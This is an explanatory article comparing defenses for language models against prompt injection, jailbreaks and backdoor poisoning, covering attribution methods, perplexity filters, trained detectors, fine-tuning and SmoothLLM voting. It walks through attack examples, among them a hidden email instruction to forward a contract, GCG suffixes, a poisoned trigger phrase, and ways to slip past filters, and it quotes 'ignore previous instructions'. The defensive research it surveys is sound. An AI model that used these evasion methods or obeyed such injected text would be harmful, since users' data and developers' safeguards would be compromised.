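# Attribution-based defenses for language models compared with prompt filters, random perturbation and certified guarantees

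## The threats, the defender's access and how a defense is judged

Attribution-based defenses protect a large language model by estimating what caused an output and then removing or blocking that cause. The cause may be an example in the model's training data, a few words of the prompt, or a passage in a web page that the model read. Some older defenses put a filter or a trained detector in front of the model. Others fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, or make many randomly altered copies of the prompt and take a vote over the answers. A few come with a mathematical proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed.

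These threats all exist because of how a language model receives its input. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents fetched by the surrounding software reach the model as one stream of text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace many of these systems' weaknesses to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Someone who can only supply data can still slip instructions into it. They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

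### Who controls which text

In one example attack, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the inbox. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools (functions that read or change something outside the model) and carry on with the results. It calls a tool that fetches fifty messages, their text enters the prompt, and the model writes its summary. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to forward a contract from the user's files to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction as though the user had given it, it will then call the forwarding tool.

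This is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads for the user. The attacker controls only one email. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents against such attacks, uses a very similar example and distinguishes two cases. In the first, the user asks only for a summary, which never requires forwarding a document, so a cautious designer could switch off the forwarding tool for this task. In the second, the user asks the assistant to summarize the inbox and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker then only needs to change the recipient, and switching off the tool would ruin the legitimate task as well.

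Hidden instructions of this kind already appear on real websites. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and found about 15,300 such instructions, some 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many had aims other than theft, such as detecting AI crawlers or protecting a site's content from them. The models they tested mostly did not comply. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading the page as plain text.

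In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might want a convincing phishing email aimed at the accounts department, which the developer trained the model to refuse, and wrap the request in a story until the model writes it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers test defenses, distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. Against an injection, the defender can compare the model's behavior with a trusted user request, such as "summarize my inbox". The defender can't do this with a jailbreak because the attacker wrote all of the user's text.

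Data poisoning happens earlier, before the assistant is in use. For example, the assistant's maker might fine-tune the model on sample email conversations from an outside supplier who had planted some in which the assistant forwards attachments whenever a message mentions "the autumn schedule". This is a backdoor, a form of poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger appears. Ordinary testing would probably miss it because the test messages would not contain the phrase. Training text scraped from the web is also vulnerable. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

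A single attack can combine these threats. A planted trigger phrase can act as a jailbreak for any request, and a stranger's email can carry a trigger into the prompt. The threats are still worth distinguishing because each requires the attacker to control something different: training data, the user's own queries, or outside material the model reads.

### What attribution means

Attribution assigns each part of the input, or of the training data, a score for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the fall in the output's log-probability when one part is removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the email model gives the forwarding call a probability of 0.6 when the whole inbox is in its prompt. Removing only the stranger's message lowers the probability to 0.001, so the message scores ln(0.6/0.001), about 6.4. Removing only the user's request lowers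 it to 0.5, so the request scores ln(0.6/0.5), about 0.2. On this evidence, the message drove the call and the user's request had little to do with it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) builds a defense for agents on this comparison.

Researchers use "attribution-based defense" for methods that score different things. Training-data attribution scores the examples a model learned from. A developer whose assistant has started forwarding attachments could use it to look for the supplier's planted conversations, but it wouldn't help against the stranger's email, which was never in the training data. Context attribution scores words or passages in the prompt. A defender can use it to try to find the words in a jailbreak that turned a refusal into an answer, or the injected passage that a suspicious sentence in the summary came from.

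Attribution-based defenses for agents often try to identify what caused a tool call. He et al. describe this as a shift from examining what the outside text contains to examining why the agent is about to act. They separate calls that the user's task supports from calls that outside text influences more than the task warrants. The advantage is that such a defense can ignore how an injection is worded. But if the stranger's email only makes the summary describe a fraudulent invoice as urgent, there is no tool call to check. He et al. exclude these text-only attacks, as well as cases where the user hands the decision over completely ("do whatever the to-do list in this file says"). Ahad, Hossain et al. also argue in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) that knowing what shaped an action does not settle whether the user authorized it.

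### What the defender can see

Some of these scores are easy to compute with one level of access to the model and impossible with another. Someone with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and can inspect all its internal computations, while someone with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two settings, one where each query also returns the model's probabilities and one where it returns only the finished text. They describe these levels of access for attackers, but the same levels apply to defenders.

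Two common sources of attribution scores, gradients and attention weights, require white-box access. A gradient measures how much the probability of an output would shift if the internal representation of an input word changed very slightly, and it is computed by working backward through the model's weights. Attention weights are internal values that control how much each position in the text draws on every other position. A company that sends prompts to a model and gets text back through a provider's API ordinarily receives neither. It does not receive the training data either, so it cannot trace a backdoor to its source in that data.

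A defender who rents the model is left with running it again on altered input. The defense by He and colleagues is designed for a defender who can intercept the agent's tool calls and order extra runs, but cannot see activations, attention or probabilities. Instead of calculating a score, it weakens the commanding language in the emails and checks whether an equivalent tool call still appears. Kim and colleagues use probabilities, which some APIs do not return, so they get them from a smaller open model that stands in for the rented one. That works as long as the two models respond to the same passages, an assumption a buyer would want to see tested on the model actually in use.

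Fine-tuning is a partial exception, since some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing its weights. Vassilev and colleagues point out that hostile text optimized with gradients on an openly released model can also work on a closed one, so a renter may have to defend against a white-box attack with only black-box access to the model.

### Attack success, utility and false alarms

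The usual measure of security is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, separates this from the share of attacks that get past the filter. An attack can get past the filter and still fail because the model itself refuses. The ASR therefore describes the whole system and can make a defense look more effective than it is. In tests by He and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with no added defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. A crude "ignore previous instructions" attack succeeded 1.5% of the time, and a note posing as an important message from the user succeeded 33% of the time. A new defense tested on Gemini with the crude attack alone would show a low ASR, mostly because the model already resists that attack.

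A defense that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, so papers also report benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system completes when there is no attack. Benign utility is informative only when compared with the undefended system's score. In the same experiments, the undefended Gemini agent completed 57.6% of its tasks, so a defended agent that completed 55% would have lost very little.

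The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defense blocks or flags. A rate of 2% sounds tolerable until one asks how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 carries an attack and that a detector screens a million messages. A hundred are hostile and 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 2% of the harmless ones, which comes to 19,998. Even if it catches every attack, only about 1 alert in 200 is real. In general, if attacks make up a share *p* of the inputs, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and its false positive rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

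*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. For half of the alerts to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. At the example's current rate, a user of the email assistant who gets fifty messages a day would have one harmless message held back daily on average and would receive an actual attack about once in 200 days, so most people would switch the detector off.

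The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, because outsiders cannot read private inboxes to count attacks. The public web is particularly easy to observe, as Google notes on its security blog. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly 1 in 100,000, and not all of those were malicious. At that rate the same detector would raise about 2,000 alerts for each real one. A finance director whom criminals have targeted may well receive attacks at a far higher rate than either figure.

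False positive rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because they are measured over different units. A detector may examine every message, while the check that Kim and colleagues propose runs only when the agent is about to take a privileged action, such as sending or writing something, so producing a plain summary never triggers it. The consequence of a false alarm also varies, since one system discards the message and another runs a second, slower check. Benchmarks are also small for measuring low false positive rates. He and colleagues measured benign utility on 92 tasks, so one lost task moves the result by more than a percentage point, and a false positive rate of 0.01% would not be detectable.

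### Tests and proofs

Every ASR depends on which attacks the testers tried. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense. Typically, a researcher runs a published list of hostile prompts. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the specific defense. If the email assistant's filter looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", an adaptive attacker will drop them and describe forwarding the contract as a routine step in company audit policy. Software can automate the search by generating many versions of the attack, scoring each by how close it came to success, and building the next batch from the best.

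Researchers disagree about how much an adaptive attacker should be assumed to know. According to He and colleagues, an attacker who sees the user's task, the defense and its feedback is unlikely in the real world, but they include one as a stress test. Nasr and colleagues follow the convention of computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Under those assumptions, they broke most of the 12 defenses they examined. The second position seems safer for an email assistant on public sale, because an attacker can buy a copy, send hostile messages to their own inbox and revise them until one works, without ever seeing the victim's screen. Attackers have less opportunity to rehearse against a private system with an undisclosed defense, so results from static attacks may be more informative there.

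No test of either kind proves that a defense is secure. If 300 attempts all fail, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%, but only for attempts drawn from the same source as those 300. The next attacker may use a different source. Nasr and colleagues state that an empirical evaluation can at most fail to show that a defense is broken.

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed, or that none can succeed more often than a stated rate. For example, it might show that a detector that flags a given hostile email will still flag it after any change of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlike testing, this covers changes nobody has thought of yet. But it doesn't cover larger changes, and an attacker who writes the whole email can change as much of it as they like.

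## Prompt filters, trained detectors and fine-tuned models

The older defenses classify text rather than trace what caused an output. A filter computes a score for a prompt, an email or a draft reply and blocks the text if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Fine-tuning trains the protected model to make a similar distinction itself, using examples of which text to obey and which requests to refuse.

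### Perplexity filtering

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁))

The sum runs over the tokens, and each probability is the one the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. In an invented example, a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is 0.001 to the power −1/4, about 5.6. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. If the last token were replaced with one whose probability is 0.00001, the perplexity would rise to about 56.

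A typing error raises perplexity much more than a reversal of meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports examples computed with the small model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237. Adding one letter instead, to make "This film is goodd", raises it to 1,045.

Researchers turned to this score in 2023 because of a jailbreak called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends a suffix of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to swap those tokens until the model begins its reply with something like "Sure, here is". The search doesn't reward readability, so the suffix is usually gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored such prompts with GPT-2 and found very high perplexity. Some harmless prompts also scored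 high, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which they report resolved the false positives.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the plain perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. It caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models. The filter needs no examples of attacks, and any model that returns token probabilities can compute the perplexity, not just the protected model.

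They also scored the text in windows of ten tokens, because a long fluent prompt can dilute the effect of a short suffix. Suppose each ordinary token adds 3 to the sum on average and each suffix token adds 9. A 20-token suffix then gives a perplexity of about 400 after 20 ordinary tokens, but only about 27 after 380. A window inside the suffix gives about 8,100 in both cases.

The filter raised many false alarms. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6% of prompts on average and the windowed one 9%. The rates ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model that computed the score. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to block one harmless query in ten. The false alarm rate might well be higher on emails, which are full of order numbers, web addresses and pasted tables that language models predict poorly.

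When Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to GCG's objective, the optimizer had difficulty finding prompts that were both effective and low in perplexity. They concluded that simple filters might work better for text than they had for images, though better optimizers could change this. Other attacks use readable prompts instead of gibberish. AutoDAN evolves them with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works.

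In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter on the Llama 2 model caught 98.6% of GCG prompts but no AutoDAN prompts. It flagged 0.25% of AlpacaEval instructions and 3.55% of harmless inputs from a second set. On another model, Vicuna, the filter caught every PAIR prompt, even though they list PAIR among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters.

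In tests by Wang and colleagues, the filter performed poorly even against GCG, letting through 62% of its prompts. It also let through every prompt from eight other attacks. The threshold may explain part of the difference between the two teams' results. Both teams set it at the maximum over a reference set of harmful requests, but they used different sets (and attacked different models). One unusual request in the set can raise the maximum enough to let most suffixes through.

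Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, avoided choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For one family of hand-written jailbreaks, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 on six models, about the same as a coin toss. This is expected, because people wrote those prompts in ordinary language. The stranger's email asking an assistant to forward a contract would pass for the same reason. Even gibberish can sometimes get through. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, cite work that beat perplexity filters by repeating the prompt or the suffix. A second copy of any text is easy to predict, so repetition lowers the perplexity.

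### Paraphrasing and retokenization

A defender can try to break a suffix instead of detecting it. GCG suffixes depend on an exact sequence of tokens, which a paraphrase is unlikely to preserve. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt before the protected model read it. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing removes the suffix but leaves the request, so the protected model still has to refuse it. On Alpaca, a model with little safety training, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%.

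Paraphrasing also lowers the quality of responses to harmless prompts, because those prompts are rewritten too. Scores on AlpacaEval dropped by 10 to 15%, and ChatGPT sometimes answered the prompt instead of rephrasing it. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can also target it directly. Jain and colleagues optimized a string that made their paraphraser return ten tokens of an adversarial prompt unchanged. The defense seems weak against instructions injected into an email, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve them.

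Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the characters but splits them into tokens differently, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". With random splitting at the best setting, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 52%. But Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%, apparently because it had learned to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokenization and did so less reliably when they were split differently.

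### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from labelled examples to recognise attacks. To build their filter, Khachaturov and Mullins collected about 419,000 machine-generated suffixes and paired each with an instruction from a public set of 52,000 harmless ones. One model splits the combined prompt into sentence-like segments. A second, a small classifier called BERT, labels each segment as harmless or adversarial, and the software deletes the adversarial ones. Because the researchers assembled the prompts themselves, they knew the correct label for every segment and needed no annotators. They report attack success below 4% and only a small loss of capability on normal tasks. The filter needs no access to the protected model.

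In that design, if the classifier flags a single segment between two harmless ones, the software ignores the flag, because a gibberish suffix rarely works from the middle of a text. This rule reduces false alarms when screening for suffixes, but it would be a poor choice for screening email, where an injected sentence sits between harmless ones.

Meta's Prompt Guard covers a wider range of attacks with a similarly small model, a multilingual classifier with 86 million parameters, compared with billions in the protected models in these experiments. Meta fine-tuned it on examples of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary text, and it scores how closely an input resembles an attack. A company can run it in front of a rented model because the classifier needs only the input text.

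Detectors of this type tend to flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. For example, an email that says "please ignore my previous message, the meeting is at four" shares its key phrase with the best-known injection. Li, Liu and colleagues built PIGuard in 2025 to reduce this bias. They wrote 339 harmless sentences containing such trigger words, and existing detectors classified only around 60% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. PIGuard is a small classifier trained partly by finding words that cause false alarms by themselves and generating harmless training examples that contain them.

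Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model fine-tuned to classify whether a conversation falls under one of a list of hazards, such as violence or weapons, and to name the category. Its first version has seven billion parameters. It can check the user's prompt alone or together with the reply. This suits jailbreaks, where the content itself is the harm. It does not help against the stranger's email, because a request to forward a contract fits none of the hazard categories.

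Checking the reply as well as the prompt can reduce false alarms. A question about how to kill a process on a server looks less alarming next to a reply about system administration. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard, another moderation model, on harmless prompts chosen because they look toxic. It flagged more than 10% of them when given only the prompt and fewer than 5% when also given the reply.

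Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check both prompts and replies for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Training begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model then writes large numbers of prompts and replies for each entry, and further steps translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier reads the prompt and a second reads the reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

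Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Its first check uses little compute to examine the protected model's internal activations, and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic. The narrow subject matter must help keep that rate low, since few ordinary conversations involve anything close to nerve agents. A company that rents its model could copy the larger classifier but not the first check, which requires access to the model's activations.

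Other detectors classify the start of the protected model's answer instead of the wording of the prompt. Candogan and colleagues take the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions of the answer and give them to a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of examples. On Llama 2, after training on 200 successful attacks and 400 harmless prompts, the detector caught over 99% of GCG and AutoDAN attacks and flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. It also needs token probabilities, which limits its use on rented models. OpenAI made available only the five most likely tokens at each position, and with these the detector caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4 and flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts.

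### Asking a language model to find the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. Before the agent reads any outside text, an off-the-shelf language model checks it for an injected prompt and quotes any it finds. Software then searches the original text for the quoted words in order, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the match. The agent continues with the remaining text, so it can still complete the user's task, such as summarizing an inbox.

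On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent, injections succeeded 55% of the time without a defense. When GPT-4.1 also filtered the tool results, none succeeded, and the filter wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. Strikingly, the same model often follows injections while doing a task but detects nearly all of them when asked to look. Shi, Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had dismissed the approach because they used weaker models and careless prompts.

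Their results with weaker models support this. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of contaminated results. When the prompt included a definition, it missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest open model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean text. When allowed to reason first, it missed 76% of the attacks. An open model with 32 billion parameters had almost no false positives or missed attacks.

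The headline figures need two qualifications. The main attacks came from four published templates, some of which contain obvious phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". The defense also did well in a later test with automatically revised templates. The 0.56% false positive rate is low for a detector, but if it held for email, a user who gets fifty messages a day would have a harmless one altered about every three or four days. Because PromptArmor deletes text where another filter would hold the message back, the user might never notice the missing sentence.

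### Known-answer detection

DataSentinel detects injected instructions by using a language model that is itself vulnerable to them. The basic method, known-answer detection, gives a separate model an instruction such as "repeat this secret key and ignore the following text", followed by the email under inspection. The model repeats the key if the email is harmless. If it follows an injected instruction instead, it may fail to produce the key, and the software then flags the email.

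An attacker who suspects this test can write an injection that tells the model to carry out the earlier instruction first and the malicious one afterwards. The model then prints the key and the email passes. DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes the detecting model as a game between two players. One searches for injections that hijack the model while still letting it print the key, and the other adjusts the model so that such injections stop it from printing the key. Shi, Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a model deliberately made more vulnerable to prompt injection. The added vulnerability does no damage because this model has no tools and its output is used only to check for the key.

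The defender needs white-box access to the detecting model to train it, but not to the protected model. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged only 0.10% of clean tool results but missed 49% of contaminated ones. It may have missed them because an injection written for an agent with banking tools does not distract a model that has no tools and a different task.

### Fine-tuning the protected model

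StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign try to train models to ignore injected instructions, which would make a filter unnecessary. They require either the model's weights or a provider that allows the right kind of fine-tuning, and the developer has to repeat the work for each new model.

StruQ adds a separation between instructions and data that the model otherwise lacks. Reserved tokens mark where the user's instruction ends and the outside text begins, and software strips those tokens from the outside text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples mixed with examples that have an instruction injected into the data. In both kinds, the target answer responds only to the user's instruction.

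SecAlign uses similar inputs but gives the model two answers to each, one that responds to the user and one that obeys the injection. It then applies direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ(*β* [log(π(*good*)/π₀(*good*)) − log(π(*bad*)/π₀(*bad*))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. StruQ only rewards the right answer, whereas SecAlign also pushes the wrong one down. Software can build the training pairs automatically by taking an instruction from one example and inserting it into the data of another. SecAlign's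 developers report attack success below 10% against a range of injections, including kinds more sophisticated than those in the training data.

Training a model to disregard instructions can make it worse at following them. Shi, Zhu and colleagues left SecAlign out of their comparison because such models did poorly on AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. A fine-tuned model doesn't flag anything, so this loss of benign utility takes the place of a false positive rate. Meta SecAlign, a pair of open models released in 2025, is meant to keep more of the original ability. It adds a separate role for untrusted text to the conversation format and uses the model's own answers as training targets, so that fine-tuning changes its general behavior as little as possible.

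Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by changing the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer). When a model starts to write something harmful, these representations differ from those for harmless text. Training pushes the representations of harmful examples away from their original values until the two are close to perpendicular, and penalizes any change to the representations of harmless examples. After this training, a jailbroken model that begins a forbidden answer tends to break off or produce nonsense. The method is appealing because it does not have to recognize the prompt, since very different jailbreaks all lead toward the same harmful answer. It still depends on the harmful examples chosen for training.

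How well fine-tuning works seems to depend heavily on how the developer does it. In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse human-written attacks by mixing them into its training data. The attack success rate for plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89% at best, and the rate for requests with a GCG suffix stayed at 95% or above. A more aggressive version, which also trained the model away from harmful answers, left it repeating the same word. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that training Google's Gemini on injections made it harder to attack and did not noticeably harm its other abilities. They do not claim that this makes the model robust, because nobody can list every possible attack to train on. They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so newer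 models are not necessarily safer.

### Phrasing unlike the training data

Detectors and fine-tuned models share a weakness that follows from how they learn. Training finds a boundary that separates the attacks in the data from the harmless text in the data. It puts no constraint on where the boundary runs elsewhere, and an attacker is free to look elsewhere. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard stopped all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online, a style it had probably seen in quantity. It let through all 315 jailbreak prompts written in Bengali and 94% of those from an attack that breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces. (The model behind it still refused or failed to answer most of these, and only 4% of the Bengali prompts produced a harmful reply.)

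More varied training data would move the boundary and might fix those particular gaps, but it would not help when the same sentence is legitimate from one person and an attack from another. "Forward the contract to our auditors" is a normal request from the user and an injection from a stranger. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give both the same label. PromptArmor avoids some of this problem by letting the guard model compare outside text with the user's task. Constitutional classifiers largely avoid it because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a classifier protecting an agent that reads email needs information about who wrote the text and what the user wanted, which more training on wording can't provide.

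### The case for filters

Filters are still useful even though a determined attacker can get around them. Most of them work with a rented model, and a company can add or replace a filter without changing anything else. They also stop people who copy a known attack without adapting it. That group may be large, since the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web mostly had no effect on models.

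A filter can also increase the computation an attack needs. Jain and colleagues point out that the GCG attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, several orders of magnitude more than an attack on an image classifier needs. A defense that multiplies the number of evaluations has some value even if attackers can still beat it. This argument has weakened as attackers have moved to readable prompts that a language model can write with little computation, but it still applies to optimized strings.

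An imperfect filter is most useful when a flag does not automatically reject the prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest sending high-perplexity prompts on to other defenses, or using the flags to spot accounts that keep submitting them. The email assistant could still include a flagged message in the summary but ask for confirmation before forwarding anything. Even a false positive rate of 5% might then be acceptable, since the user would need only one extra click, and only when the assistant was about to send something.

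## Randomly perturbing the prompt and taking a vote

Another way to defend a model is to make several copies of the prompt, alter each at random, run the model on all of them and compare the answers. The defender needs no list of past attacks and, in most versions, no access to the model's weights. Most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and even the one from early 2025 used older models such as Vicuna and Llama 2. The measured success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasons the method works or fails should still apply to newer models.

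### Fragile suffixes

The idea came from a finding in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) that GCG's gibberish suffixes often stop working when a few of their characters change. Changing one letter can alter how the surrounding text splits into tokens, which breaks the exact sequence the suffix depends on. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Altering between 5% and 20% of the suffix's characters at least halved these rates in nearly every test. At 10%, some kinds of alteration brought them below 1%.

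### The SmoothLLM algorithm

Suppose the employee who wants a phishing email adds a GCG suffix to the request. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt and alters a fraction *q* of the characters in each, choosing new positions every time. It can replace scattered characters with random ones, insert random characters after them, or overwrite one continuous patch. It picks positions from the whole prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix begins, or whether there is one. The prompts in the Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. With *q* at 10%, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in such a prompt, and about nine of them fall in the suffix.

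The protected model answers every copy. A judge function, JB, then assigns each answer a 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and a 0 if it doesn't, and the software takes a vote:

*V* = 1 if (1/*N*) Σ JB(LLM(*Qⱼ*)) > *γ*, and 0 otherwise

Here *Qⱼ* is the *j*th altered copy, LLM(*Qⱼ*) is the model's answer to it, and the threshold *γ* is normally 1/2. The user receives an answer picked at random from those that agree with the vote. If seven of nine copies lead to refusals and two to a phishing email, the user gets one of the seven refusals.

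In the GCG experiments, the judge only searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every other answer as a jailbreak. With that judge, *V* = 1 means that most copies got an answer without a refusal phrase, which is also the normal result for a harmless request. The user then receives one of those answers to a garbled version of the question.

A tie counts as a refusal, so with two copies an attack has to succeed on both. Swapping 10% of the characters in each of two copies reduced GCG's success rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the attack must therefore have succeeded on a single altered copy at least 13.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 1% for the fragility of suffixes. Judging from an appendix, Robey and colleagues seem to have measured fragility by running the whole defense, including the vote, which may explain the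 discrepancy.

### The arithmetic of the vote

Let *p* be the probability that one altered copy defeats a particular attack. If the copies are independent and *N* is odd, the probability that most of them defeat it is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *pᵗ*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With *p* = 0.8 and nine copies, the sum is about 0.98, so the vote reduces the attacker's chance from 20% to 2%. With *p* = 0.4, it is about 0.27. A single altered copy would have stopped this attack 40% of the time, and the vote stops it only 27% of the time. Adding more copies makes the difference larger. With 25 copies, the two probabilities become 0.9996 and 0.15. (The certificate for SmoothLLM uses the same kind of sum, with an added assumption about when a suffix breaks.)

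Voting therefore turns a defense that works fairly well on a single copy into a very good one and makes a poor one worse, with the dividing line at *p* = 0.5. The random alteration has to provide the protection, since the vote only makes the result more consistent.

The calculation applies to one prompt at a time, so an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose the alterations always defeat one half of the attacks and defeat each attack in the other half with probability 0.2. The average probability is 0.6, for which the formula with nine copies gives 0.73. The vote actually stops all of the first half and only 2% of the second, or about 51% overall.

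A defender can move the dividing line by changing *γ*. If one refusal among nine copies is enough to block the prompt, an attack with *p* = 0.4 fails 99% of the time. But if each garbled copy of a harmless question has a 5% chance of being refused, the defense will block 37% of these questions.

Robey and colleagues tested a variant with such a tilted threshold, which in some cases returns the answer to the unaltered prompt. They report that it kept the attack success rate low and restored the model's normal performance on a test of following instructions. The written rule is puzzling, however, because it returns that answer when the vote finds no jailbreak, even if the noise has defeated an attack and the answer is therefore harmful. The software presumably does something different.

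### Results and loss of answer quality

With more than six copies and random swaps, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. The main comparisons use the best combination found of *N*, the number of copies, and *q*, the noise level, but a defender facing an unknown attack would have to choose both in advance. In a separate comparison with these fixed at ten copies and 5% noise, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%, about as low as with a perplexity filter.

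SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4, and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. It still did better than the perplexity filter, which left PAIR's success rate at 81% on Vicuna.

The noise also worsens answers to harmless prompts. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna normally scored 77.4%. With 5% of characters altered in patches and a vote over 20 copies, it scored 71.9%. With scattered swaps and only two copies, it scored 58.8%, not far above guessing. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) later reported a larger loss at SmoothLLM's default settings of ten copies and 10% swaps. An AI grader preferred Vicuna's answers to reference answers 61.5% of the time without the defense and 27.8% of the time with it.

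Heavy noise also distorts the security figures. When Robey and colleagues altered 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. This reply is harmless, but it counted as a jailbreak because it contained none of the judge's refusal phrases. With only a few copies, the measured success rate of attacks sometimes rose as the noise increased.

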